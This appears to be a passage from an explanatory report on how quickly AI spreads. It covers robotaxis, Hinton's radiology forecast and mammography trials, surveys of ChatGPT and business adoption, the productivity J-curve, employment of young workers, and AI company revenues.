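| Nobody is in the car except passengers | Achieved, in parts of 15 US cities |
| Nobody helps the car, even remotely | Not achieved |
| A privately owned car takes its owner anywhere without help | Not achieved |

Brooks says "self-driving car" originally meant a private car. It took about 36 years to get from Dickmanns's motorway demonstration to a regular service in San Francisco, which fits only the loosest meaning of the term. Cars that fit the stricter meanings have not arrived yet.

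A taxi company's finances depend more on how many cars each remote worker can look after. If each worker can handle 50, the company has eliminated most of the driver's labour, but if each can handle only two, it has mainly moved that labour to an office. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help, although Brooks says people believe it is every few miles.

### Fleets and lawsuits

Each additional taxi needs sensors, electricity, cleaning, repairs and somewhere to park. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026, when its annual revenue was about $350 million, by Brooks's latest figure. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of driving almost two. This is less of a disadvantage against human taxi drivers, because they also spend time looking for passengers.

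*Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* (Sriram) describes some of the work involved in running robotaxis. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, opened an 80,000-square-foot depot in October, and Waymo pays Lyft for every car that is ready for use. Lyft's finance chief said robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale, and blamed hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI.

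Responsibility for accidents also shifts from individual drivers to one company. A bad human driver endangers the people nearby, but a mistake in Waymo's software could be in every car, which is why the November recalls covered the whole fleet, though the fix can reach every car too. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, was the first to offer a regular service in central San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and the company wasn't entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

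### Hinton and the radiologists

At a Toronto conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. He also said "It might be ten years", according to Inside Story, though many retellings omit this.

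Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites government projections that the number of radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to keep growing until 2055, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025). These two projections could also be wrong.

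Adoption can be slow even when AI tools are available. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising an article by Deena Mousa, notes that US regulators have approved hundreds of AI models for medical imaging, but hospitals still can't find enough radiologists.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, thinks Hinton's two claims differed greatly in quality. Hinton was an expert on whether AI would be able to diagnose disease from images, but whether hospitals should train fewer radiologists also depends on many things outside his expertise. According to The Decoder, Hinton has since admitted that he was too early and focused too much on image analysis.

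His advice may have done some harm. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Training radiologists takes many years, so a hospital system that stopped training them in 2016 couldn't have reversed the decision quickly.

### Why automating a task doesn't remove the job

Radiologists also discuss results, carry out image-guided procedures and advise other doctors on which scans to order. A hospital that removed them would need someone else to do those things. It would also lose the person who answers for mistakes, and some malpractice insurers don't cover harm caused by AI.

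Even large time savings may not reduce the number of jobs if demand grows. Suppose a radiologist spends half the week reading breast scans, and AI cuts that work by 44%, as it did in a Swedish trial. That saves 22% of the week. If the number of patients then grows by 28%, the clinic needs as many radiologists as before:

0.78 × 1.28 ≈ 1.

Growth of that size is realistic. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now recommend adding women aged 70 to 74 and at least those in their late forties. A programme for women aged 50 to 69 would then cover ages 45 to 74, a span of 30 years instead of 20.

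Hinton's failed prediction is good evidence that automating one task doesn't quickly eliminate a profession. But hospitals could still need fewer radiologists if AI took over most of their other tasks too, or if demand stopped growing.

### Where AI did change radiology

Breast screening was an unusually good place to start. The work is repetitive, and most images show no cancer. Many programmes also require two radiologists to read each image independently, so AI can do the second reading while a human stays in charge.

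MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national programme, randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. With AI, about 90% of examinations needed only one radiologist. The trial and two studies of ordinary practice found more cancers with AI than without it.

| Programme | Randomised? | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | With AI | Reduction in reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
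| Sweden (MASAI) | Yes | 5.0 | 6.4 | 44% |
| Denmark | No | 7.0 | 8.2 | 33.5% |
| Germany (PRAIM) | No | 5.7 | 6.7 | Not reported here |

The Swedish figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the Danish and German ones from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that an early analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants had found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which could just about have been chance.

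Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the patient, so a better measure than the number found is the number of *interval cancers*, those that doctors discover between one screening and the next. MASAI found 12% fewer with AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to check that AI wasn't worse, and AI met that standard. Researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear, so faster computers couldn't have sped up this part of the trial.

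*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the people running a programme choose how suspicious an image must look before it gets a second human reading. That choice determines the saving, so the 44% figure also isn't a measure of how capable the AI is. A cautious hospital can start with a small saving and increase it as the evidence improves.

So Hinton was partly right about the task. If he had predicted that within ten years AI would replace one of the two people who read a mammogram, he would look right today.

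### Does software spread faster?

Taxis and hospitals may be poor guides to how quickly LLMs will spread, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing and most customers already own a computer. Brooks accepts this, but points out that businesses have to reorganise their work around new software, and that some wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change.

A reader asked Brooks whether these periods are getting shorter, perhaps to ten years for generative AI. Brooks replied that the reader was making the same "this time is different" mistake as everyone else in his examples. He is right that the reader offered no evidence, but whether technologies now spread faster is a factual question that can't be answered by naming a common mistake.

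Brooks's main software example, Linux, was also harder to adopt than a chatbot. A company had to replace its existing operating system to switch to Linux, whereas an employee can try a chatbot in a browser tab. In DX's survey, AI's share of code at participating companies reached about half within four years of ChatGPT's release. These companies are probably keener on AI than most, but such fast adoption is still hard to reconcile with a 20-year rule. Brooks himself wrote in January that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over the previous year or so.

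The "free copies" argument also has a weakness, because every use of an LLM takes expensive chips and electricity. Serving ten times as many people therefore costs the company much more than copying a file, though it doesn't have to build a depot in a city like Nashville to serve customers there.

| Obstacle | Robotaxis | AI in radiology | Chatbots | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machines for each customer or city | Yes | Few | No | No |
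| Official approval before use | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Unusual situations | Serious | Serious | Common, often harmless | Common, often fixable |
| Who catches mistakes | Remote staff, sometimes too late | A radiologist | The user | Tests and a reviewer |
| Reorganising work | New fleets and depots | New reading procedures | Little for one person, more for a company | New review procedures |

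Unusual situations affect all four, but their consequences differ. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion or undo a change, and a chatbot user who gets a strange answer can ask again, but a driverless car can't undo a wrong turn into a construction site. This is a good reason to expect chatbots and coding assistants to spread much faster than driverless cars did, at least when someone checks the output before it matters.

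The advantage shrinks when people let AI act without checking its work. When a chatbot gives medical advice to a patient, no radiologist reviews it. A coding agent that can change a bank's payment system may do damage before anyone notices, so the bank has good reason to want evidence closer to Waymo's 270 million miles than to a successful demonstration.

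## How quickly are people and firms adopting AI, and what slows them?

Chatbots have spread much faster than driverless taxis. By December 2026, four years after its release, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Yet in spring 2026, about four in five US firms said they weren't using AI in any part of their business. Both figures measure adoption, which can mean trying AI, using it often or changing how an organisation works.

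### Trying, using and reorganising

Even within one office, many workers may have tried AI while far fewer use it daily or have seen their work change. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots were likely to matter most, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, but only 7% did so every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. Even in workplaces with active programmes, only about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks as a result, such as checking what the AI wrote.

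IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT as more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users. The weekly count indicates more than a one-time trial but doesn't show frequent use, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who works with it all day.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
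| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

OpenAI's user count doubled three times in 23 months, then took about a year to grow by half. Growth that year was slow until August, and then OpenAI added 200 million users in 60 days, a product manager told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*. Extending the trend in October 2025 would have produced a forecast much too high for the following summer, and extending it that summer would have produced one too low for autumn.

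OpenAI also misjudged how quickly people would adopt ChatGPT. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, it had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It got there about eight months late. A target isn't quite a forecast, but this one was too high, while forecasts of AI companies' revenue for the same year were too low.

Nobody outside the company checks these counts, and OpenAI sometimes changes what it reports. In June it announced a billion monthly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A monthly count includes people who visit only once a month, so comparing June's figure with December's weekly count makes growth look slower than it was. Just over 100 million people, roughly 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it.

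### How a new question doubled the answer

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 17, 2025, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function", according to Poleg, who charts the results. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that interviews showed some people who had answered "no" were using AI for things like hiring and accounting. The new wording almost doubled reported use, according to TechInformed.

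The share of firms using AI rose from about 9% at the end of June 2025 to 18% at the end of the year, according to figures from the Federal Reserve (2026), but the survey question was reworded in between. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, under the old wording, business use grew by 68% in the year to September. At that rate, use doubles in about 16 months, rather than the six months suggested by the Federal Reserve figures.

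The measured adoption rate also depends on whether one counts firms or people. If one firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each don't, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives both kinds of figure, and Allen adds a survey of individuals.

| What the survey counted in the United States | Date | Share |
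|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | June 2025 | About 9% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |

These figures measure different things, and none is the true rate of adoption. The second row is more useful for estimating how many companies might buy software, and the fourth for judging how many people's work AI affects. The 41% may be higher than the 32% partly because people use chatbots without their employer's involvement, as many Danish workers did.

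The share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI.

Firms in the survey also say whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. According to TechInformed, adoption was at first lower than firms expected, then grew faster than they expected, and by late 2025 roughly matched their forecasts. The researchers suggest that firms were learning what AI was good for. If so, firms got better with practice at predicting their own use of AI within a couple of years, though the record is still short.

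### Agents and profits

The most quoted source on larger companies is an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the 2026 survey ran from May 4 to June 8 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Over a third of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, so the results can't be compared with the Census Bureau's, which include many tiny firms.

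McKinsey asks where companies are *scaling* AI agents, which roughly means putting them into wide use rather than trying them out. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation was doing so in IT, the most common area. Knowledge management followed at 11% and software engineering at 10%, while manufacturing was at 3%.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. But the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's profit was essentially unchanged from 39% in 2025, according to IT Brief Australia.

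Respondents may be wrong about their productivity, as METR's programmers were. But even real gains can fail to raise profits. Employees may spend the time they save on things of little value, or the AI may cost as much as it saves. If all the firms in an industry become more efficient and cut prices, customers benefit and profits stay the same. The profit figure is also the share of respondents who see *any* effect, so it wouldn't rise if firms that already benefited began to benefit more.

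### Why firms hold back

Cost and uncertain benefits both slow adoption. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that operating costs are limiting the use of AI at several companies in McKinsey's survey. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, cites a survey in which about half the firms using AI said it had not yet been profitable. Firms can also give AI the wrong tasks at first if they assume that the same tasks are hard for AI as for people.

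Rapid progress may be another reason for firms to wait before adopting AI. A company that spends a year building a procedure around one model's weaknesses may find that the next model doesn't have them. Waiting can therefore make sense for each firm, even when it makes the whole economy look slow to adopt AI.

Adoption is probably slow mainly because a new technology is worth much more after a firm has reorganised around it. The economic historian Paul David argued this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), using the example of electric motors to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and didn't reach half until around 1920.

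Factories changed over in stages:

1. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.
2. Owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors, each of which turned a shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the building and the layout stayed much the same.
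3. Owners gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could now put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

Most of the benefit came from the third stage, but an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to pull it down. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants. When these conditions were met in the 1920s, productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of that rise.

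Someone who uses a chatbot to draft the same weekly report for the same three managers is at the second stage. At the third, the company might ask whether anybody needs the report. The comparison is limited, though, because changing a procedure is cheaper than demolishing a factory, and the software company that told its engineers to double their output reached that goal in under a year. David's case also covers only one technology, which succeeded.

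### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes time and money, and official statistics mostly don't count the result as output. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how this distorts measured productivity. When firms begin to invest in training and new procedures, the measure is too low, because that work counts as a cost but yields no recorded output. Later it is too high, because firms are using assets that never appeared in the accounts.

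Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around AI, so the firm gives up 20 units of output. After that, all 100 make goods again and produce 15% more than before the redesign. The new arrangements, valued at those 20 units, last five years, so they lose a fifth of their original value, or four units, each year.

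| Year | Goods produced | Value of redesign | Measured productivity | Productivity including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | | |
| 1 and 2 | 90 each year | +10 each year | 10% lower | No change |
| 3 to 7 | 115 each year | −4 each year | 15% higher | 11% higher |

The official figures leave out the redesign. Someone who looked only at those figures in year 2 would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. In year 3, that person would see a jump of 28%, from 90 to 115, although the real improvement was 11%.

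These effects can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after adjusting for uncounted investment connected with computers and software, US productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

But a failed investment looks the same at first. If the ten workers had spent two years on a useless redesign, measured productivity would also have fallen by 10%. Disappointing statistics are therefore compatible with a J-curve but aren't evidence of one, and enthusiasts could use the theory to explain away any number of bad years.

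### Pay and working hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to their survey to official records of pay and hours. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. If chatbot users' pay rose by 6% and that of similar non-users rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

They found no effect on pay or recorded hours for workers or workplaces. Their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they had become much more productive.

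The first version of the study, published in 2025, ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The March 2026 version has more on how work has changed, but its pay records still end in December 2024. That was before programmers had the agents they now use, so the study can't show what has happened since.

The study's results on hours and pay are also a weaker test of productivity than they sound. Most chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks for their employer, so their hours wouldn't fall. Their pay would rise only if the employer shared the gain. If chatbots made people 4% more productive and a quarter of that gain went into their pay, pay would rise by 1%, which is too small an increase for the study to rule out.

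Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers, but they were too few to affect the average. People who change jobs often get a pay rise anyway, so chatbots may explain only part of the difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard compare their results to the low point of a J-curve, with wide adoption and heavy investment but little visible return. That may be right, but their data on firms' finances stop in 2022, so they couldn't test it.

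### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is reducing employment, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of US workers through payroll records up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in *exposed* jobs, where AI could do or speed up many tasks, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs.

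That doesn't mean 19% of those jobs disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The gap comes from dividing one by the other:

(1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.81.

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened, mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than because more of them left their jobs.

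Critics have proposed other causes for the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* mentions research that blames remote work, which makes new staff harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains after they control for remote work. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it, and they report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is smaller in national surveys.

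Other researchers have looked for the same pattern. Silicon Canals describes a Census Bureau working paper on US industries. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) studies US unemployment. Hernæs and Kostøl's *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (2026) uses Norwegian records and also summarises a Swedish study. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports results from Germany's ifo Institute and the EU agency Eurofound.

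| Place | Group | Latest data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers |
| United States (Silicon Canals) | Ages 22–24, exposed industries | Ten quarters after ChatGPT | Employment 12% lower |
| United States (Fairlie and Wu) | Recent graduates | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
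| Germany (Infobae) | Ages 20–24, exposed occupations | 2026 | 14% fewer full-time workers than in 2022 |
| Sweden (Hernæs and Kostøl) | Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | Early 2025 | 5.5% decline |
| Norway (Hernæs and Kostøl) | Young workers, exposed occupations | February 2026 | About zero, but imprecise |
| European Union (Infobae) | Ages 15–29 | 2025 | No disproportionate effect |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If graduates who can't find work as programmers take other jobs, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among new graduates. Before the summer of 2026, Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that their unemployment might be the highest in years. Eurofound's age group also includes teenagers and people in their late twenties, which could hide a change among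 22-year-olds.

Researchers disagree more about the cause, which is best studied by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Two teams did this in Denmark and got different answers. Humlum and Vestergaard saw the same decline in young people's employment, but firms that promoted chatbots cut back no more than others. Bonin and colleagues measured employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 against each firm's earlier growth trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% further below trend than at similar firms without AI. All of the shortfall came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than the equivalent of 100 full-time employees.

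Later data explain only part of the difference, since Bonin and colleagues already found a gap of 6% after two years. The two teams also defined adoption differently, one by asking workers about their employer and the other by asking firms. The central bank's method also has a weakness, because it projects forward each firm's growth from 2021 and 2022, which were unusual years of recovery from the pandemic. If the firms that took up AI had recovered fastest, they would have fallen furthest behind that projection even without AI. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap.

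A study of 41 countries adds some support for an effect on junior staff. *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (Kishan, 2026) reports that over five years, senior employment at companies adopting AI rose by 6.7% while junior employment fell by 3%. Here too, firms chose whether to adopt AI, so adoption may not have caused these changes.

Denmark is a good place to look for AI's effects because 42% of its firms used AI in 2025, about twice the EU average. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said in September that the expected transformation from AI had begun, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). But the bank found no clear effect on total employment, and ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* reports that the bank doesn't expect a material one before the end of 2028.

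### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned the case for slow change into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Like Brooks, they think invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds, and that adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change. They expect the full economic effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

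They also warn against reading too much into user counts. One survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours is the better figure to compare with David's, because he measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors, not the share of factories that owned one.

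The main objection is that AI, unlike an electric motor, could do some of the work of adoption itself. It can write training manuals, move data between old systems and answer employees' questions. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that much of today's effort to fit AI into companies will become unnecessary once it can act as a remote worker, joining meetings and using the same software as everyone else. Adoption could then be slow for years and speed up suddenly. Dwarkesh Patel instead argued in December 2025 that slow adoption is mostly a sign that AI still lacks important abilities, because companies hire people all the time and an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee.

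If Patel is right, adoption will follow capability closely and the analogy with factories is misleading. There is some evidence for this in programming, where AI's share of the code at companies in DX's survey nearly doubled in one quarter as the agents improved. But even an excellent new employee can't approve their own work, and where mistakes are dangerous, firms would still want evidence of reliability first, as with Waymo's cars.

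The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about how likely it is to arrive soon.

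### What the revenue figures show

Revenue is the strongest evidence against the view that adoption is slow, because customers don't pay for tools just to say they have tried them. Anthropic published its IPO prospectus in October 2026. The revenue figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) for the third quarter, and from Mediasat for OpenAI.

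| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Prospectus, annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Prospectus, annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Prospectus, annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus, half-year figures |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Media reports |
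| OpenAI, one quarter of late 2026 | $10 billion | Statement by its finance chief |

US rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but half-year figures are normally unaudited. The last two rows are even weaker evidence, because neither comes from published accounts.

Companies also often quote *annualised* revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it earned over the past year. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to $46 billion a year, but its revenue over the previous twelve months was less than half that. Reported losses can also mislead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the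 company's value. Anthropic's operating loss was $0.7 billion.

Revenue can grow fast without many more people using AI. Anthropic mostly charges by use, so a customer who switches from a chatbot to agents that run all day can pay many times more. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. But the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900, and they included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. For a company of that size, $100,000 is less than the cost of one employee, so that spending could come from a serious trial or a few keen teams.

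Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from a factor of about 2.5 between the first and second quarters of 2026 to about 1.4 between the second and third. Understanding AI asks whether demand for Anthropic's coding products is approaching its limit. One quarter isn't enough to tell, and even the slower rate would roughly quadruple revenue in a year.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $107 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of the world's output. A business can grow very fast and still be too small to show up in national statistics, so the revenue figures don't yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but they could soon. If Anthropic kept up even its slower pace for two more years, its annual revenue would reach about $1.3 trillion, more than 1% of the world's output. Unless growth falls well below that pace by 2028, AI will be spreading much faster than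 electricity did.
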